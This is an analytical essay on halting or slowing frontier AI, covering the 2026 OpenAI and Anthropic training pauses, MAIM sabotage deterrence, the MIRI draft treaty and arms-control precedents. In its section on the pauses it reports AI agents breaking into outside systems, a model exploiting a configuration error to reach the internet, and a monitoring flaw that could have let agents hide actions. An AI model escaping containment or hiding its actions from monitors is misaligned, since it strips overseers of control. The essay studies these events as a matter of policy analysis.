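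**Coordinated slowing** is a milder measure than a halt. In 2026 the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, both called for it. The essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

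Evaluators inside a company could learn within days that a model had escaped its test environment, but that discovery wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down. A company that slowed alone would lose customers to its competitors. A joint slowdown could run into the same antitrust problem as a joint refusal of military work, so governments would have to permit or require it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

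### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These pauses were small trials of what a halt would involve:

| Pause | What stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
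| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking skill, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

OpenAI's first response was narrower and quicker. On 20 July, it shut down the service that ran isolated environments for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume, according to its own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and customer products continued, and OpenAI acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

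OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

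The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

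The trials show that a large company can stop its most dangerous training within days and restart it, and they give a rough idea of the cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. A company that spent $1 billion on compute for such work would spend about $200 million more to monitor it.

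These pauses provide much less evidence about whether rivals could halt together. Each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and each had an urgent reason to stop because its own systems had failed. OpenAI announced the October restart on the 23rd, about three weeks after it happened. A rival government could not rely on such late notice, because a large data centre's registered clusters could exceed MIRI's training cap many times over in three weeks.

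### What a halt would cost

The largest loss from a halt would probably be the benefits of better general-purpose AI, especially in medicine. Scher and colleagues would keep current models available and allow specialised medical AI, so a halt would not stop all progress. But a more capable general model might find a treatment that a specialised program would miss. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. If better AI would eventually cut those deaths by 5% and a halt delayed this by ten years, about 5 million more people would die. Nobody knows the real figure, which could be close to zero or much higher.

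Economic losses could also be large. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a halt that kept output 1% lower than it would otherwise be would cost more than $1 trillion a year. The United States would give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues admit.

*Investors* would lose part of what they have spent on chips and data centres. The chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at the prices Scher and colleagues give. The owner could still use them to run existing models, but a company that bought them for training would probably lose much of their value. If the US government seized such property, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners, so taxpayers would bear some of the loss.

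Researchers would lose freedom because American and Chinese officials could interview them and monitor where they work, and they could face penalties for publishing a better training method. US law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private individual, produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. AI research would be a much wider field to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

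Armed forces would have to let foreigners learn about some of their most secret computers. The draft would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Military data centres could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but inspectors would still need to be sure that nobody was training a prohibited model there. An intelligence agency might reasonably fear that a rival would learn how much computing power it had and where to attack it.

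The agreement would also concentrate power. Its executive council would start with only the United States and China, which could amend the treaty for every other member. The council could have tools to switch off other countries' chips remotely. The head of the technical body could change the training caps for 30 days without the council's approval. Someone who controlled these offices could deny AI to rivals while secretly keeping it for themselves.

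Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company would probably control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but much weaker if AI remains a tool that many competing companies and governments have, because the treaty would then replace many centres of power with two.

All these drawbacks grow with the length of the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. Some AI companies hope to shorten the safety research by having AI systems do it. The MIRI researchers object that a system able to solve the safety problem might be too dangerous to trust. Neither side can show how long the research would take, so governments that agreed to a halt could not estimate its drawbacks in advance.

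### Cheating, better algorithms and states outside the agreement

Opponents of a halt argue that a state would cheat by training a model in a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

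This reply holds only for very large violations. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. In about eight months, they could match the compute used for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, a state would need 10,000 hidden chips, which other states would have a good chance of finding. Verification could probably stop a state from secretly getting far ahead of today's best models, but it could not reliably enforce a cap as low as this one.

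A more basic flaw in the inspection procedure is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites, because a short-notice inspection needs the agreement of everyone on the executive council. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's spies to fill this gap, and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Spies may find a suspicious building, but they can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing. The draft would be stronger if neither country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

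*Better algorithms* could defeat the compute caps even if nobody hid any chips. Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. To keep up, the registration limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and below one within three years. A single invention can reduce it more sharply, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by cutting the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

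Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to ban the research. A ban would probably slow progress a great deal, because most scientists obey the law and many experiments need large clusters. But it's the hardest part of the agreement to verify. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. A new algorithm may fit on a memory card, which makes it harder to detect than a hidden data centre, whose electricity use others can measure.

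Existing models may also make this problem worse. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on stopping new training because they thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to AI research. By July 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents were completing some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, although people had to intervene in more than half of those successes. If agents eventually need much less help, a state could use permitted models to do prohibited research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask AI systems to do, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

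*States outside the agreement* are a smaller problem, at least at first. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, so joining would be the only way to get either. This argument is convincing for most countries, because they depend on imported chips. They could smuggle in a few hundred chips but would struggle to build a frontier data centre.

An agreement would probably be hard to enforce against a major power that joined and later left. China already makes some of its own AI chips, and a government that had decided to withdraw would have little reason to disable its computing clusters first. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, sanctions would hurt the other members far more than sanctions on North Korea did, and any attack on its data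 centres would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

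## Enforcing limits by sabotage or force

Some supporters of strict limits on AI think governments must be ready to attack a project that breaks the limits, even one in a nuclear-armed country. Sanctions, which failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, might also fail against a state that expects AI to make it dominant.

### From air strikes to a draft treaty

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in *Time* magazine. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban with no exception for armed forces. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange"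 to make large training runs less likely.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that governments should destroy a rogue data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. This corrects a common misreading but doesn't answer Vice's objection, because a nuclear war would kill as many people whoever started it. Yudkowsky's answer to that objection is his belief that everyone will die if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions.

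*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could restrain states without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. The paper calls this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals have a motive to do so because the state building the AI may use it to dominate them, or may lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper also argues that a treaty would be ineffective without a threat of force behind it.

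Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would let any member take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, to stop a state from developing superintelligence. The attacker would need credible evidence and, except in an emergency, would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change the government.

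Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack, but the clause also covers attacks on states that never joined or have left. Those states are the most likely targets, and the promise would not bind them. The treaty's executive council would review each attack only afterwards. The council would start with just the United States and China, so each would help judge its own attacks.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. That strike did not start a wider war, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it, so it does not show that other governments will accept a state's reasons for attacking a dangerous project.

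### What must be true for sabotage to deter

MAIM can prevent a bid for dominance without causing a war only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, disable it in time and keep the fighting limited.

To deter a project, rivals must see it and be able to tell how close it is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is difficult because compute is an unreliable guide to progress and a breakthrough could come too fast for rivals to notice. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information and that spies can learn a lot from inside AI companies.

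Their reply is convincing for today's companies, whose security Barnett and Scher consider far too weak to keep out a determined state, but less so for a secret military project. Barnett and Scher suggest rivals could agree to let each other see more, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing observation flights over their territory. That could work, but it would require some of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

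Rivals can probably disable a data centre, at least for a while. But its owner may have copied the model to another site, and its researchers still know how to train the next one. According to the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the attack on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret and more determined nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many Iranian centrifuges with a computer worm around 2010, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and were fighting Iran again in 2026. Supporters of MAIM can reply that delay is enough, because a government may never start a forbidden project if it expects to lose every data centre it uses for it.

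An attacker could try to stop the supply of chips instead. Barnett and colleagues think one state, acting alone, might impose a halt on the production of new AI chips as a last resort. Most advanced processors come from Taiwan, so imposing one by force could mean a war over the island.

Sabotage also conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, protecting models and training methods from theft. Better protection would help keep terrorists from getting a dangerous model, but it would also make AI projects harder for a rival state to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defences, which could have made one side feel safe enough to attack, so they limited those defences in a 1972 treaty. A similar treaty for AI would require each government to leave its best projects open to attack by the other's intelligence agencies, which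 could then steal the models too.

Whether rivals can act in time depends on what Barnett and Scher call breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose the danger begins with a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Training it would take about four months on 10,000 hidden H100 chips, but only about 12 days in a known commercial data centre with 100,000 of these chips, if its owner switched it to the forbidden project. Rivals would have to notice the change, convince themselves it was dangerous and attack within those 12 days.

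A government that fears being too late will want to act on weaker evidence, which leads to more attacks on innocent projects. Faster decisions can therefore make MAIM more dangerous. Barnett and Scher are unsure how likely or stable such a regime would be.

**Keeping the response limited** is the hardest condition to guarantee, because the victim also decides how far the fighting goes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, from spying and covert sabotage up to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They want states to make this ladder clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. Both steps would help, but a data centre may also run military software, so its owner could mistake an attack on an AI project for the start of a wider war.

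*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals can threaten them only with missiles, which is dangerously unstable. Measures short of military force would then be useless just when a government most needed an alternative to war. The paper accepts that deterrence would have a large benefit if it worked, because both sides would slow down and avoid the dangers of a race.

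The victim of covert sabotage has no reason to stop trying if it thinks its training run failed by accident. If it learns that a rival was responsible, it may be deterred, but it may also retaliate.

### Why the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The two differ in what triggers a response:

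| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A project that could lead to dominance through AI |
| How a rival knows | Nuclear explosions | Estimates by its intelligence services |
| When it must respond | It can wait until after the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Chips, data centres and time |

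A state whose submarines would survive a nuclear attack can wait until it is certain one has happened, since nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for medical research. But a state that relies on sabotage to stop a rival's AI project has to act on an estimate, because by the time it has proof, the rival might already have a superintelligence.

A threat to wreck a data centre is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country, because carrying it out seems less suicidal. But a government that would lose only some chips and a year's work may take the chance, especially if it thinks superintelligence would make it safe forever.

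Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison, because the attacker also has to strike before the weapon exists. Israel in 1981 and the United States in 2025 attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments have been more cautious about stronger opponents. In September 1964, the month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites. An American attack on a Chinese AI project today, or a Chinese attack on an American one, would be much riskier.

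### Whether to attack a suspected training run

Suppose a nuclear power has forbidden its rival to train models above a certain size. Its intelligence service watches 200 large data centres in the rival's territory, two of which are secretly training such a model. The service's methods flag 90% of sites that break the ban and 5% of sites that don't. On average, they will flag about two sites that are breaking the ban and ten that aren't. Most warnings will therefore be false, as with nuclear alarms, and a flagged site will have only a 15% chance of breaking the ban.

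Now suppose that a forbidden run, if nobody stops it, has a 20% chance of causing an AI catastrophe. An attack would stop the run half the time. It would also have a 5% chance of starting a great-power war, whether or not the site was guilty, and the war would be as bad as the AI catastrophe. An attack then lowers the total risk only if:

chance the site is guilty × chance the attack works × chance of AI catastrophe > chance of war

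At 15% confidence, the attack would remove a 1.5% risk of one catastrophe (0.15 × 0.5 × 0.2) and add a 5% risk of another. The government would need to be more than 50% sure before attacking made sense.

A second source could justify an attack, but only narrowly. If it is independent of the first and flags 90% of guilty sites and 10% of innocent ones, a site that both sources flag has about a 62% chance of being guilty. Attacking it would then remove a risk of 6.2% and add one of 5%. But if both sources depend on the same informant, the second adds no evidence. Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source was an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up.

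The confidence a government needs also depends heavily on its other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Confidence needed before attacking |
|---|---|
| As above | 50% |
| The chance of war is 2% instead of 5% | 20% |
| The chance of war is 10% | 100% |
| An AI catastrophe is ten times as bad as the war | 5% |
| It is ten times as bad, and certain if the run continues | 1% |

The last row is close to Yudkowsky's view. A government that held it could justify attacking a site that was 99% likely to be innocent. Better intelligence about the site would not settle his disagreement with Vice, which is about how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe is.

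Such a low standard of proof would also undermine deterrence. A rival obeys a limit to avoid being attacked. If it expects attacks even on data centres that comply with the limit, it gains little by obeying and may hide its projects or strike first.

Even if each attack were careful, the risk of war would add up. If a government attacked ten sites over the years, each time with a 5% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40%. The central trade-off is that an attack meant to prevent a catastrophic war can start one, even when the suspected project never existed.

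The government could ask questions before attacking. The MIRI draft would require the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. With an inspection, the whole process could take about a week, a delay that matters little if the suspected training run needs four months but a great deal if it needs 12 days.

An inspection could prevent a war if it found ordinary commercial work. But if the United States or China used its veto over inspections of its own sites, that would not prove guilt, since a military data centre may contain other secrets. The government considering sabotage or force might then have to decide with little more evidence than it had at the start.

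### Threats that exist without anyone's approval

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. In their view, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". States can already sabotage one another's projects, and a state that feared for its survival would consider doing so regardless of what researchers recommended. Barnett and Scher agree that threats of sabotage may be the default if sabotage is easy enough.

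Scher and colleagues defend their enforcement clause with a similar argument. They point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, but written rules could at least require evidence, limit the targets and specify when an attack must end. Yudkowsky adds that governments should announce in advance what they would fight over, because he thinks uncertainty about this led to both world wars.

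Refusing to discuss sabotage won't make it impossible, but that doesn't mean governments should adopt it as a policy. A leader who has publicly promised to attack any forbidden project may feel bound to do so, to avoid looking weak, even with only 15% confidence that a project is forbidden. Without that promise, the leader can wait for better evidence, although a rival may then misjudge how far it can go.

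Governments can make a war over AI less likely without threatening to attack anyone. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between American and Chinese officials, which would let one side ask about a suspicious site before acting. States could also keep large AI projects away from cities and separate from the computers that run their nuclear forces. Governments would give up little by taking these steps compared with a halt, and the steps would be useful even if MAIM failed.

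Building new means of sabotage is harder to justify as a precaution. If a rival discovers them, it may strengthen its defences or move its projects underground, leaving missiles as the only way to stop those projects.

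## Getting costly limits adopted

If governments don't want to enforce limits on AI by attacking one another, they have to persuade states to accept those limits. States have occasionally accepted painful limits on weapons, and four attempts since 1945 suggest what persuaded them and what went wrong.

### Four attempts to limit weapons

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Landmine ban, 1997 |
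|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Very high: the American monopoly on the atomic bomb | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Uncertain: defences that might not have worked | Low for most members, higher for those that fear invasion |
| Verification | International ownership and inspection | None | Each side's own satellites | Members' reports on their own stocks |
| Who moved first | The United States made the offer but would have disarmed last | The United States, alone | The United States proposed it, and both sides accepted limits together | Canada, other middle powers and campaigners |
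| What failed | The Soviet Union refused | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | The United States left in 2002 | The largest powers stayed out, and five European states left |

The **Baruch Plan** failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international controls or American disarmament should come first. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority control uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only after these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, within three months. Baruch's order would have let foreigners inspect Soviet industry while the Americans still had the bomb, whereas the Soviet proposal required the Americans to disarm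 before they could check anything. Neither was adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

In November 1969, Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme and ordered the destruction of its stocks, without waiting for an international agreement. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use, since germs act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the attacker's own troops. They also worried that poor countries might copy a cheap weapon. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, credit pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations for the 1972 convention that followed. That pressure mattered, but Nixon could give way more easily because the armed forces would lose so little.

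The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States could tolerate this violation because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

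The **missile defence treaty** limited a weapon that both the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to fear, because a side that had it might be tempted to strike first and the other might build more missiles in response. American officials proposed limits in 1967, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, saw nothing wrong with defending his country. Talks began only in late 1969. By then each side had a programme to trade, as the Senate had let an American system go ahead by one vote a few months earlier.

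Cheating on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was difficult because missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted an illegal one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The treaty ended when the United States gave six months' notice and withdrew because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

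The landmine ban began when Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments in October 1996 to sign a treaty by the end of the following year. He and his allies had given up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country could block a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed. Members have since destroyed over 55 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

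After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines to slow a Russian attack. They left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty doesn't let a member leave during a war, so a country that fears an invasion has a reason to leave before one begins. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably lead to the same behaviour.

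### Whether the same conditions hold for military AI

In the three successful cases, leaders thought the weapon was of little use or both sides would be safer without it. They also expected either to notice cheating in time or to survive it. Fear alone was not enough, since the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

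Most military AI meets neither condition. Armies in Ukraine want more autonomy in their drones, and the United States made AI central to its targeting in Iran. Cheating can take minutes, because a state can copy software or switch on a hidden mode.

Fujimoto and Benz list three more differences between AI and nuclear weapons, drawn from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The missile defence talks took two and a half years, long enough for companies to replace today's AI models several times. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures as another tool, in which rivals tell each other more about what they are doing without agreeing to cut anything.

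The two leading AI powers are also closer to the position of 1946 than to that of 1972. In November, Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," using the abbreviation of "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If he believes this, he has little reason to accept a cap while the United States is ahead. China has equally little reason to accept a cap that would keep it in second place.

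Some measures meet the conditions. A state that keeps AI out of its launch decisions is safer even if its rival cheats, as the United States was after giving up biological weapons. Large armed ships without crews, like missile-defence radars, take years to build, and other states can see them.

### Obstacles in the United States

The Trump administration rejects binding international limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the November summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. This is a little more open than his position in September, but it rules out most drastic measures, since a halt to frontier AI would destroy a lot of value.

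Trump's main domestic alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might usefully discover that a company ignores its own controls, but none of these commitments stops an armed force from using a model as it likes.

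**Industry lobbying** makes a binding law harder to pass. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want safeguards. Lobbying can also fail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws that several large technology companies had wanted.

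Defence jobs may prove a more lasting obstacle. In January 2025 the weapons company Anduril announced a factory in Ohio to mass-produce autonomous aircraft and other systems, and it expects to employ over 4,000 people there. Ohio's members of Congress will hear from those workers if someone proposes to ban what they make, but nobody will thank the members for a war that a ban prevented. A restriction is therefore easier to pass before the factory opens, though that is also when its supporters have the least evidence that the weapon is dangerous.

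### What the Democratic majorities can do

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 12 November they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They take control on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith of Washington is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island the Senate's. Both have chaired these committees before, and Reed co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate committee's clauses on military AI.

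The Democrats can't pass a law over Trump's objection without many Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, the Democrats would need 35 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans to override a veto. Congress did override Trump's veto of the 2021 defence authorisation, according to Legal 500, but that bill included money for almost every member's district.

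Some Republicans who know the subject are also leaving Congress. They include Joni Ernst, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and warned that Directive 3000.09 was not written for the present pace, and Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation. Democrats need to find new Republican partners.

The new majority can investigate without anyone's permission. Smith says his first priority will be oversight, with more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. He also wants to examine contracts with private companies. His committee could demand the evidence missing from the debate about Iran, such as how often AI tools proposed a wrong target and how often an officer caught the mistake.

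Congress has less control over money already committed. The Pentagon says that by the end of September it had committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion it received from the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill. A new majority can refuse future requests but will struggle to recover those funds.

The Democrats also disagree about how far to go. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Senator Slotkin wants the Pentagon to field AI quickly, but with limits. The moderate clauses from the defence bill are the most likely to unite the party. If the current bill fails, the new committees will have to start again in January.

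### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American version has "SI" where the Chinese has "AI".

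An incident channel could prevent a war. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and it is currently unclear how Washington would convince them otherwise. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a similar case in an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But a channel helps only if someone with authority answers, and the September statements did not define an incident or specify who would be at each end.

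The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". He described the agreement differently elsewhere in the same interview, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

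The first version could forbid a drone from choosing a tank as a target by itself. The second would require almost nothing, because a human is already involved in launching every major military operation. Under it, a general could order an invasion and leave all the targeting to machines.

Neither version appears in a written statement, and for now the understanding is known only from one official's description of a conversation. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to keep AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

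A formal round of the dialogue was to follow on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published any results from it by early December.

The American and Chinese armed forces have been holding their own talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime group met in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th to discuss dangerous encounters. The two sides are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements inside the American government have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, for the fourth time in 2026.

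Trade disputes limit what these talks can achieve. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry complained on 1 December that such rules were meant to suppress its AI industry, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. China would probably ask for an end to these rules in return for accepting any cap on AI, but Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

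### Falling support for voluntary rules

Governments are becoming less willing to sign even unenforceable promises. Since 2023 they have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 of the more than 90 governments, or about two-thirds, endorsed the summit's document. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 41% endorsed the declaration.

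The 2026 declaration affirmed human oversight and called for risk assessments, testing and openness about how AI affects decisions. The United States and China declined to endorse it, although the United States had endorsed the earlier documents. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) argues that this made other countries hesitate. It also quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each country would gain if all showed restraint but fears that others will exploit its restraint.

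Brekelmans' explanation fits a ban on autonomous weapons much better than it fits this declaration. A country does not give its enemy a weapon by testing its own software more carefully, and it could have signed the declaration and then ignored it. Some governments probably didn't sign because they wanted to please Washington or avoid a precedent. If so, better verification would not persuade them to sign, but a change of American president might.

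### What polls show

In a late 2020 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about using autonomous weapons in war. The question described these as weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", and contrasted them with drones whose targets a person selects. Of the respondents, 61% were opposed and 21% were in favour.

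The wording didn't mention what the weapons could achieve or whether an enemy had them, though voters would hear both in a real debate. Michael Horowitz tested the effect of such facts on American adults in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Support for the weapons rose when people learned that other countries were developing them or that they would protect American troops. These are therefore good arguments for a government that wants to defeat a ban, and the war in Ukraine has made them more familiar.

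Americans do seem willing to give up some speed for safety. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9 percent preferred speed. But the question didn't mention armed forces or a lead over China. Both polls also predate the Iran war and the break-in at Hugging Face. They show that a candidate could support limits without much risk, but they don't show that many people would change their vote over the issue.

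### Whether only a disaster will open the way

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, expects fatal AI mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", VOA reports. Many supporters of drastic measures assume the same.

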